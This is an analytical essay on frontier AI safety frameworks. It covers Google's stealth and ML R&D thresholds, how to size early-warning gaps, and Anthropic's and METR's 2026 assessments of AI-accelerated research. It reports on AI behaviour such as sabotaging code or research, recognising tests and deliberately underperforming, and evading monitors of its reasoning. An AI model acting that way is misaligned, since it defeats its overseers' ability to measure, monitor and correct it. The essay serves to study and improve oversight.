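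Google reasons that misalignment can become dangerous before AI speeds up research very much. The Gemini 3 Pro report cites an argument by Phuong and colleagues that a model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The model would need basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the best humans, but it wouldn't need to be a great researcher. For example, an assistant that fixes bugs in training code has plenty of chances to sabotage that code, even if the assistant saves the company only a few hours a week.

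Conversely, a model that is highly capable at research but has no stealth ability might triple the pace of progress while monitors caught every unwanted action. A reviewer therefore needs both results, because the TCL gives no warning that research is about to accelerate and the ML R&D alert gives no warning that a model can hide what it is doing.

When a model reaches the TCL, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including from sensitive internal uses. If the remaining risk is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have tendencies that would lead to significant harm. This exception is hard to apply safely because a model with good situational awareness may recognise a test and behave differently.

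The TCL is still stronger than what it replaced, because it has rules for accepting or rejecting the risk. Google's September 2025 version described its misalignment levels as exploratory and gave them no such rules. But Google sets alert thresholds only for CCLs. Its early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to the TCL, but no marker below the TCL requires a response plan.

### How wide the gap should be

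An alert threshold has to be low enough that a model just below it today won't reach the main threshold before the next assessment. If the measured ability doubles every T months and assessments are M months apart, the ability grows between them by a factor of

2^(M/T)

The early-warning level has to be below the main threshold by at least the factor by which time horizons grow between assessments. If assessments are six months apart, that factor is about 1.8 at the long-run doubling time of about seven months, 2.8 at the doubling time of about four months in several recent estimates, and 4.1 at METR's fastest estimate of 89 days.

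The company also needs time to put safeguards in place after a model crosses the alert level. If this takes three months, the gap has to cover M + 3 months.

| Ability doubles every | Assessments 3 months apart | Assessments 6 months apart | 6 months apart, plus 3 months to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.4 |

A critic proposed that OpenAI halt at a two-month time horizon, which is about 350 working hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months and assessments are six months apart, the early-warning level should be 124 hours, because a model just below that level at one assessment could be followed by one near 350 hours at the next. If OpenAI also needs three months to prepare, the level should be 74 hours.

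Measurement error can lower the alert level much further. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and counted cheating as failure, the top of the confidence interval was 3.5 times the central estimate. Allowing for an error that large would put the alert at 21 hours. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so it would have triggered an alert set at 21 hours but not one set at 74.

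Drafters also have to choose T, and the central estimate isn't a cautious choice. Suppose a company assumes that the ability doubles every seven months, but it actually doubles every four. A model just under the alert level crosses the main threshold after about 3.4 months. The company then has a dangerous model without safeguards for 2.6 months before it finds out. If the company assumes 89 days and the true figure is seven months, a model that has just crossed the alert level needs more than 14 months to reach the threshold, so the company prepares a year early.

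An outsider checking Google's gap would have trouble finding either M or the threshold. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Google says in its current framework that it assesses models at various points, but the framework sets no maximum interval and requires the full assessment only before external release. If researchers used a model internally for nine months before its release, the gap would need to be 4.8-fold, assuming a four-month doubling time.

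The 2024 version also gave an example figure for the first ML R&D threshold, a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. The current version refers to progress "substantially accelerating". Google DeepMind explained in the Gemini 3 Pro report that it had set these CCLs by overall judgement because the dangers from AI research were too abstract and uncertain to model quantitatively. For cyberattacks, it had reviewed more than ten major incidents with experts and estimated the cost of each phase. Its caution about AI research is understandable, but without a numerical threshold, nobody can calculate how far below it to set an early-warning level.

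Anthropic's twofold threshold is numerical, but acceleration is hard to measure. If the acceleration factor minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo guessed for coding uplift, and assessments are six months apart, the alert would be at about 1.4. METR's estimates of Anthropic's actual speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so an evaluator could hardly tell a company at the alert from one at the threshold. An alert for an effect threshold should therefore probably rely on tests of ability, because ability can change before the pace of research does.

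### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes steady growth, but companies release models one at a time, and some are much better than the last. A gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubles the 80% time horizon, so a single breakthrough that added seven points would multiply the horizon by about 2.6. That release would close nearly all of a 2.8-fold gap, before counting any ordinary progress.

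The doubling time will probably also shrink if AI starts to speed up AI research, which is what a threshold for recursive self-improvement is meant to detect. METR's November estimate surprised even the AI Futures Project. A company that bases its gap on last year's trend is assuming that AI won't speed up the research.

Tests stop being useful when models score near the top or the bottom. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on Google DeepMind's older cybersecurity test, but none of the 13 on the newer one from start to finish. The older test leaves almost no room to show improvement, while the newer one gives a model that is close to solving several challenges the same zero as a model that can't begin. Neither result is much help in estimating how many doublings remain. An evaluator could give partial credit for completed steps or add challenges of intermediate difficulty.

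Percentages cause a related problem because they can't keep doubling. A success rate can rise slowly from 2% to 10%, jump to 80%, and then slow down again near 100%. A model may therefore go from an alert level of 40% to a threshold of 80% in a few weeks, even though the gap looks large. Drafters should either convert the score to a measure that grows steadily, such as a time horizon, or set the alert near the score where the rapid rise begins.

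A model's behaviour during the test can also spoil the measurement. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. *Gemini 4 Argon*, also by thezvi, describes much higher awareness of evaluations in Google's newest model, with conflicting evidence on how much it affects the results. If a model deliberately does worse when it recognises a dangerous-capability test, a wider gap between the early-warning level and the threshold helps only if it covers the amount the model is holding back. Tests of stealth are especially vulnerable, since a model that is very good at hiding its abilities might also hide its skill at stealth.

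### Anthropic's buffer and checkpoint

Anthropic's early policy set a fixed buffer, with tests meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Anthropic later dropped the fixed multiple and relied more on its own judgement of how much a model might improve before the next test.

A sixfold margin in effective compute provided about six months of warning at the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024. At ninefold annual growth, the rate in the example in Anthropic's current policy, it would provide almost ten months. If the pace of progress doubles, those times fall to about three and five months.

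If a company schedules its tests by compute, for example at every fourfold increase, a buffer measured in compute still covers the gap between tests when progress speeds up, because the next test comes sooner. But engineers don't build security systems any faster when training runs grow, so the buffer also needs a minimum length in months.

Anthropic's other early marker was a checkpoint for models that could do a range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It was concrete and easy to explain, but models soon outgrew it, so it was no longer useful as an early warning. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tests, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. That success rate may not meet the checkpoint's standard of being able to do the work. Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the buffer,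 the checkpoint or the AI R&D-4 tier.

### Levels that models have reached

In November 2025, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its critical capability levels (CCLs) for machine learning R&D. The model solved three of 11 challenges on situational awareness and one of four on stealth.

The evidence was less clear by October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI R&D, which bears on the company's acceleration CCL. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved, which bears on the automation CCL. If "any team" in the automation CCL means at least one team, automating the work of a small group whose whole job is one of those components could be enough to reach it.

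In the summary quoted by thezvi, Google also said it couldn't rule out Gemini 4 Argon "approaching" the stealth TCL if the model had no safeguards. The same sentence covers the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons but neither of the ML R&D CCLs. An alert threshold is supposed to detect when a model is approaching a CCL, while reaching the CCL brings the full duties. The TCL has no alert threshold, so the framework doesn't specify what should happen when a model approaches it. Google did add safeguards, including a system for monitoring its agents.

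METR concluded in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement and could not fully automate AI R&D, Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. It reached this conclusion without a time horizon estimate that it trusted. That was reasonable for a level as high as Critical, but the same evidence might not have shown whether the model had reached a lower one.

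OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reported the first crossing of a lower tier. GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, while its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI called Astra its first externally released model to meet the threshold. This implies that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were below High, but an internal model may have reached it earlier. The date of the first internal crossing would be more useful, because this capability matters most inside the company.

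| Model | Assessed | AI research levels | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Both CCLs ruled out; well below the alert | Cyber alert crossed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Below Critical, according to METR | No trusted time horizon |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | No significant end-to-end acceleration; some components automated | May be approaching the stealth TCL and the cyber and biological CCLs |
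| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Below High | Critical for cyber |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical for cyber |

OpenAI did more in response than its 2025 framework requires for self-improvement at this level. Thezvi credits the company with admitting the result and increasing its monitoring and alignment checks, but doubts these would be enough when it mattered most. He points out that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. That finding would be directly relevant to the stealth TCL in Google's framework.

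High might give about 16 months' warning of Critical. This rough estimate assumes that a model at High doubles research effort and that λ in the growth model is 0.5, which makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. It also assumes that the excess over 1 (initially 0.4) then doubles every five months until progress reaches Critical's factor of five. The doubling time comes from a guess about coding, and the estimate ignores compute, so the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

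On the same assumptions, progress would reach Anthropic's factor of two about six months after High. But Anthropic said it had met its threshold in the same month that OpenAI announced High. This is partly because Anthropic counts expected progress, and it may also be further ahead. One company can reach its lower tier about as late as another reaches its main threshold, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a lower tier gives early warning.

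### False alarms, moving alerts and vague levels

Google's cyber alert threshold offers the best available record of what happens after a warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed it first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also crossed it, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. Google confirmed that the 2025 models had not reached the CCL. Gemini 4 Argon was the first model for which Google said it couldn't rule out an approach to a CCL.

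An alert is supposed to mean that the CCL may arrive before the next assessment. This one stayed on through several assessments, which a critic could call a run of false alarms. But Google kept cyber safeguards in place in the meantime, so it was better prepared when the danger came closer. The drawback is that a company can't use an alert that is always on to decide when to do more. After the second or third crossing, Google could have added another marker closer to the CCL.

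False alarms would be more disruptive in AI research than in cybersecurity, because cyber safeguards mostly inconvenience outside users, whereas restrictions on research models slow the company's own work. Researchers who had put up with those restrictions for a year over a danger that never appeared would have good reason to resist the next alert. This is a reason to attach light duties to the earliest level, such as more frequent testing and a draft of the safeguards, and to save the heavier ones for a level nearer the threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, similarly lists "pre-hazard" thresholds separately from the hazardous ones.

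Moving an alert is risky, as Google's biological alert shows. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed that alert in 2025. Google then revised its method to consider the harm a model would probably cause in the real world as well as what it can do. Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert because of this change, even though it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another.

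Google DeepMind had evidence for the change. Experts who tried to get help from Gemini 3 Pro with detailed attack scenarios mostly found that it saved them time but didn't give them the missing steps. The company also said it would keep its safeguards. Still, less than a year later it could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the biological CCL. The revision may have been correct for Gemini 3 Pro but left too little margin for the next model.

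Vague wording makes it easier to explain away a warning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes TCLs as good practice and recommends that other companies consider something similar. But the author finds the stealth TCL "notably vague" and can't tell which evaluations would determine whether a model had reached it, even though it is arguably the most important TCL to get right. Google also doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs in practice from "severe" harm, which is the only difference between the TCL and the CCL for biological and similar weapons.

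The GovAI author also objects that the framework doesn't specify who can block a deployment, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when outside experts get involved. These gaps matter more for an early warning than for a main threshold. A company will find it hard to do nothing once a model has plainly reached a dangerous level, but it can more easily delay when a model may reach that level in six months, so somebody needs the authority to insist on spending money now.

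Anthropic has said that adding earlier levels may be sensible. Its acceleration threshold already gives some warning of full RSI, but the policy sets no lighter duties for a smaller speedup, such as 1.4x. A company with only one level must either declare that it has met the threshold or carry on as before, and in a doubtful case it will be tempted to carry on.

The case for earlier levels is therefore strong, provided that the company can't raise them whenever they become inconvenient. The gap calculation suggests that a company should be allowed to raise an alert level only if it tests more often or publishes evidence that the danger begins above the main threshold. If that threshold corresponds to a time horizon of 100 hours, horizons double every four months, and the company assesses its models every six months, the alert can be no higher than 35 hours. To raise it to 59 hours, the company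 has to assess its models every three months. To raise it to 70 hours while still testing twice a year, it has to publish evidence that the real danger begins at about 200 hours. A model that crosses the alert and turns out to be harmless is a reason to look for such evidence, but doesn't justify the change on its own.

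## Judging whether the threshold has been met

Anthropic judged itself against its AI R&D threshold three times in 2026. In February it used the old test, replacing an entry-level researcher, and decided that its newest model was below the threshold. The other two decisions used the current test, doubling the rate of progress. In August it decided that AI had made its research faster, but not twice as fast. In November it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of progress that it expected but had not yet observed.

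### February: a survey of 16 employees

On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level test. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work no longer helped it decide, because the model scored too close to the maximum. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

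People who use a model every day may well be a better guide than a benchmark to whether it could replace a junior colleague. But the survey covered only 16 people, all of whom worked for the company that wanted to release the model. The company can also easily explain away an awkward result unless it decides beforehand how many people have to answer yes. If two of the 16 think the model can do the job, managers can dismiss them as outliers or ask what those two have seen that the others haven't.

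METR reviewed a broader claim in Anthropic's February Risk Report, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. METR didn't think the report adequately supported the claim and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Opus 4.6 may not have been the best model Anthropic had at the time. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and didn't make them generally available until June. Even a correct determination about a released model can leave outsiders knowing little about the model that is doing the research.

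### August: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), published on the 14th, assessed the company's models as of 15 July and rated the risk from automated R&D as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the 186 pages, found that Anthropic held this rating with noticeably less conviction than before because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's public conclusion that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

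METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

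Anthropic described its estimate of 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2", which was accurate but would also have been accurate for an estimate of 1.1. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the vague wording, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review and still let METR publish the 1.97 figure in November. It is also hard to see how knowing the estimate was just under two would help a competitor speed up its research.

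Anthropic said more about causes. Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued into July. METR later reached a similar view. A company could therefore have doubled its pace in late 2025 without meeting the threshold, then met it in 2026 at the same pace because AI had become the main cause.

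### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of work for one person. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

The team held about fifteen interviews and examined staff surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, and data on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on agents. thezvi quotes METR as saying that the two employees it worked with most closely were probably the best informed at the company about measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

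METR published two posts on 5 November, covering different dates. One reviewed the August report and assessed Anthropic's position as of 15 July. METR agreed that the models of that date posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR therefore mainly disagreed with how confident the August report sounded.

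In the wider assessment, METR estimated the pace in October. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. More models had finished training since the July cut-off. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, which finished in August to September, and Model 4, which finished in September to October.

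Anthropic's technical report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider who ran the same calculation on public models would have got a lower number only because the unreleased models were missing.

METR judged that interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace. In October, employees reported a roughly 12-fold gain, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If they exaggerated by the same proportion both times, the gain did double, even though the 12-fold figure is too high. But METR suspected that they answered carelessly, in which case both the figure and the doubling are weak evidence.

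Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than her colleagues. She read their report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. She was writing in November, so her view doesn't contradict that of the researchers who leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it as of July.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, but not what it was.

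Thezvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit the evidence together. The redacted material may therefore not settle the question either way.

### How close 1.97 is to 2

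In the example from Anthropic's policy, a developer's effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if the pace doubles. At 1.97 times the normal pace, it grows about 76-fold (9^1.97).

Ninefold growth is only an example, but it illustrates how small the shortfall was. It corresponds to about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a company with a factor of 1.97 would end the year 0.4 points short of a full doubling, which is less than the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The company would need a year and about six days to make two years' progress.

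| Estimate | Factor | Growth in effective compute over a year, if ninefold is normal | Time to make two years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October, all developers' models | 1.4 | 22-fold | 17.1 months |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 report | 1.7 | 42-fold | 14.1 months |
| METR, October, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 | 65-fold | 12.6 months |
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | 76-fold | 12.2 months |
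| Threshold | 2 | 81-fold | 12 months |

No one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold. METR's 95% confidence interval for its benchmark estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, which corresponds to 27-fold to about 470-fold on the same scale. If Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 has a similar proportional error, there was roughly a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which lowers that chance somewhat.

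The verdict for July therefore depended mostly on the burden of proof. The odds that the threshold had been met were close to even, so Anthropic could hardly have shown that it was safely below the threshold, as its 2025 policy required. Under its current policy, however, the threshold counts as not met when the case is doubtful. A rule that took effect at a 30% chance that the threshold had been met would probably have applied in July.

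### How the baseline could tip the result

Suppose Anthropic was gaining 27.6 ECI points a year and would have gained 14 without AI. Its acceleration factor is then 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. If an analyst lowers the estimate of the rate without AI by 0.2 points a year, to 13.8, the factor is exactly 2 and the threshold is met.

METR's October figures leave even more room for disagreement. If the old average pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, the other 20% would have happened anyway, and Anthropic's current pace without AI would be 1.18. Under Anthropic's policy, the speedup factor due to AI is the actual pace divided by the pace expected without AI, which is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. (Adding AI's share of the increase to the old pace instead gives the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.) If AI's share stayed at 80%, the total speedup would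 have to reach about 2.7 for this factor to reach 2.

That calculation assumes that Anthropic could have kept up its old pace without AI. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and if the company would have slowed to 0.95, the factor is 1.9/0.95 = 2. So the same models and benchmark scores could put a company well below the threshold or exactly on it, depending on how fast one thinks it would have progressed without AI.

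The policy also requires a doubling of the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed significantly. METR instead compared the present with an average over 19 months. If Anthropic's fastest stretch was 10% quicker than that average, the factor of 1.9 drops to about 1.7.

The estimate also depends on whose models are included. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included all developers, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and be a reason to trust the lower figure. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would be a reason to trust the higher figure. METR has not settled which explanation is right.

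### November: three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires filing a prospectus that describes the company's business and risks. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

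On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it did not base this determination on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current models as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic's system card (the technical and safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic said that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff.

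Both statements can be true. A doubling is a change of pace across several models, so one model can't demonstrate it alone. Suppose Mythos 5.2 and its predecessors have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.9 times the baseline, and the company expects the next model to raise it to 2.2 by spring. Anthropic can then correctly report that Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold and that the company has, because the policy counts an expected doubling. Still, anyone who read only the system card would have misunderstood where Anthropic stood.

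Besides the two baselines and the plausible role of automation, the acceleration route requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Outsiders can only partly check each condition.

| Condition | Public evidence in November | Redacted evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the pace expected without AI | About 1.6 on METR's central figures; 2 if progress would otherwise have slowed by 5% | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
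| Twice the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help | 1.9 times an average for 2024–25 | Key intermediate measures |
| Automation plausibly a substantial cause | METR guesses about 80% | Most of the reasoning behind the 80% |
| Further acceleration likely if the trend continues | METR saw no major bottleneck, but had little confidence in this | Details of bottlenecks; forecasts for future models |

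The condition on cause is the easiest to satisfy. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but can't account for how long it has lasted. This argument works well against a single breakthrough, which would produce a one-time jump, but is weaker against hiring or experimental compute, which a company can keep adding. Still, the policy requires only that a large role for automation be plausible, and it clearly is.

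On the two baselines, the public evidence fits what Anthropic wrote. It falls a little short of showing that a doubling has already happened, but it makes a future one quite likely. With the multiplier at 1.9 and rising, Anthropic didn't need a bold forecast to expect a doubling. If the excess over 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo guessed for coding uplift, the multiplier would rise from 1.9 to 2 in about three weeks.

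The same arithmetic makes the August decision harder to understand, because Anthropic could apparently have made its November determination then. In July the policy already counted expected progress. Starting from 1.97, the factor would have reached 2 in about a week. Even if Anthropic was right that its estimate was too high and the true figure was 1.7, the factor would have reached 2 by about the start of October.

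Anthropic may have had a good reason to wait. Whatever caused the 2025 speedup might have been about to weaken, or a new model might have performed worse than expected in early tests. But Anthropic doesn't say in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its forecast changed between August and November or whether it only began to give more weight to the word "expect".

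### What the determination changed, and how people reacted

Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still assessing the underlying data and what meeting the threshold implied, and that more reports would follow. As of 12 November, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have included the determination in the prospectus because a company can be sued for leaving something important out of one.

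Anthropic had planned to have measures in place by the time it reached this point, mainly tighter security and thorough logs of its own AI development. The logs matter because, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus, people may lose sight of some processes and find them hard to understand and control as Claude takes on more of the work. The company also aims to make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined, but none of these plans requires it to slow down.

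On 5 November, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering where it stood against its policy and what new safety steps it was taking. The determination came five days later, before that analysis. This is the wrong order for anyone who wants to check the determination, though investors were entitled to know promptly.

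Supporters of Anthropic can point out that it invited METR in, gave it more access than METR had expected and declared the threshold met before the data made that conclusion unavoidable. Zinner notes that if the company had waited for benchmark trends to prove a doubling, it would have been acting on research that was already finished. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that he was at first sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic reveals a good deal that it doesn't have to.

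He is less satisfied with the redactions. He wants Congress to see METR's full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said the company was still weighing their pros and cons.

Before the determination, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin had listed version 3 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* among Anthropic's failings because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. The determination somewhat strengthens Calvin's complaint, because the company has now met its threshold and is free to decide what follows. Amodei's best answer would be to show that the planned measures are working, since the value of a flexible policy depends on what the company does under it.

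### Checks for an outside judge

Anyone judging whether the threshold has been met should check when the data end. The August report had a cut-off of 15 July, and METR published its review of that report just over 16 weeks later. At double the normal pace, a company makes more than seven months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. A reviewer could ask the company for a short update on the day of publication, with its latest estimate and the name of any better model it has trained since the cut-off.

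The company and the reviewer should also agree on the baselines before either sees the results. They could set out three assumptions about the pace of progress without AI, for example that it would have slowed, stayed level or risen with spending. If all three give a factor above 2, it is easy to conclude that the threshold has been met. If only some do, the company should publish the split instead of a single verdict.

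METR's planned check on how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety would have helped identify the cause of the speedup, as well as the company's priorities. A company can improve its models faster by moving chips from safety work to capabilities research, without any extra help from AI. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

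The reviewer's independence needs checking too. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The more lasting problem, which METR also acknowledged, is that a reviewer who criticises a company's redactions could lose access next time. A law or contract guaranteeing access for several years would help, as would giving a third party the final say over redactions.

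Within Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has met its threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as McCandlish, who has also publicly defended withholding much of the evidence. He may be right about both the threshold and the withholding, but someone else should check his conclusions.

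Anthropic may sometimes want to find that the threshold has been met. It was about to attempt what could be the largest share offering ever, and some investors would welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast, though others might worry about regulation or the risks themselves. Whoever judges the question should therefore examine a finding that the threshold has been met as carefully as a finding that it has not.

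A determination based on expected progress also needs a record of past forecasts. Anthropic keeps its forecasts private because they could help competitors, but they become less useful to competitors as they age. Each quarter, the company could give a reviewer a sealed forecast with the expected acceleration factor, the date and a range, then publish it six months later beside the actual result. If its forecasts had been too low four times in a row, anyone judging the threshold would know that it had probably been met the next time the company said it had not.

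## Deciding which internal deployments need a safety review

A company that has met its AI R&D threshold still has to decide which internal uses of a model need review before they begin. Staff might ask the same model to summarise a meeting, rewrite the software that trains its successor, or run ten thousand experiments overnight. One common proposal is that "large-scale" internal deployment should trigger a safety case review, in which someone with authority reads the argument that the deployment is acceptably safe and must approve it before the deployment can begin.

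What the model can change and how long it works before a person looks at the results matter more than the size of the deployment. Large deployments also deserve a review, but size alone is a poor way to identify the dangerous ones.

### Google's change from "large-scale" to "high-risk"

Of the three companies, Google comes closest to requiring approval before internal AI research can proceed. It already reviewed safety cases before external launches of models that had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models at its ML R&D CCLs. Flynn and colleagues explained that such models might take actions nobody had directed, and that Google would probably build them into its own AI development process.

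Under the September text, Google could begin a "large scale" internal deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" had found the safety case adequate for every CCL the model had reached. Google never defined "large scale", and five hundred agents would be a lot for one research team but very few for the whole company.

In April 2026 Google replaced the phrase with "high-risk internal deployments". It defined these as releases to its employees "for use cases with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Its two examples were building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D.

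| | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployments covered | "Large scale" | "High-risk" |
| Definition | None | Release to employees for uses that could enable severe threat scenarios |
| Models covered | At an ML R&D CCL | At an ML R&D CCL, or at the stealth TCL |
| What the governance function must accept | The safety case for each CCL | The remaining risk, with a safety case if the model is at a CCL |
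| Further development | No such review | No such review |

The new wording covers small deployments in sensitive places. For example, it would cover five agents maintaining the software that controls who can copy a model's weights, because that software is security infrastructure, even though the deployment is not large-scale. The April text also applies a lighter assessment to models at the Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth, which they may reach well before a CCL.

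The new wording no longer covers large deployments that look harmless. If 20,000 agents answer employees' questions about Google's code, the September text would probably require a review, while the April text requires one only if somebody can see how the agents might enable a severe threat. Uses also change, and under the April text somebody has to notice when one becomes high-risk. For example, agents that answer questions about the code in March may be fixing it by June.

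On balance the change is an improvement, because how a model is used is a better guide to danger than the number of copies. But Google could have kept both criteria by writing "large-scale or high-risk". It also left the change out of the framework's list of revisions. Flynn and colleagues' post still refers to large-scale deployments, even though Google updated it on the day it published the April text, so anyone who relied on the post would have the wrong rule.

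The timing of the review is a bigger weakness. Google has to fully assess a model's capabilities only before its first external release, so the model could do high-risk work inside the company before anyone has established that it has reached a level that requires a review. For one of the two CCLs, acceleration level 1, a prior review is almost impossible by definition, because a model reaches that level when Google "has" already used it to speed up AI progress substantially. A review can still stop Google from expanding the deployment. Automation level 1 doesn't have this problem, because it describes an ability that Google can test in advance.

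Both versions also exempt further development, so Google can keep training and testing a model at a CCL without this review, as long as it judges the security adequate. The exemption made more sense when training meant adjusting weights on a fixed set of text. An agent that runs experiments for a research team counts as deployed, but an agent that practises running the same experiments during training is still in development, even if both can execute code on the same computers.

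### Reports at Anthropic and safeguards at OpenAI

Anthropic mostly tells the public about its internal models after it has started using them. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than the models in an earlier report. A model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" qualifies automatically.

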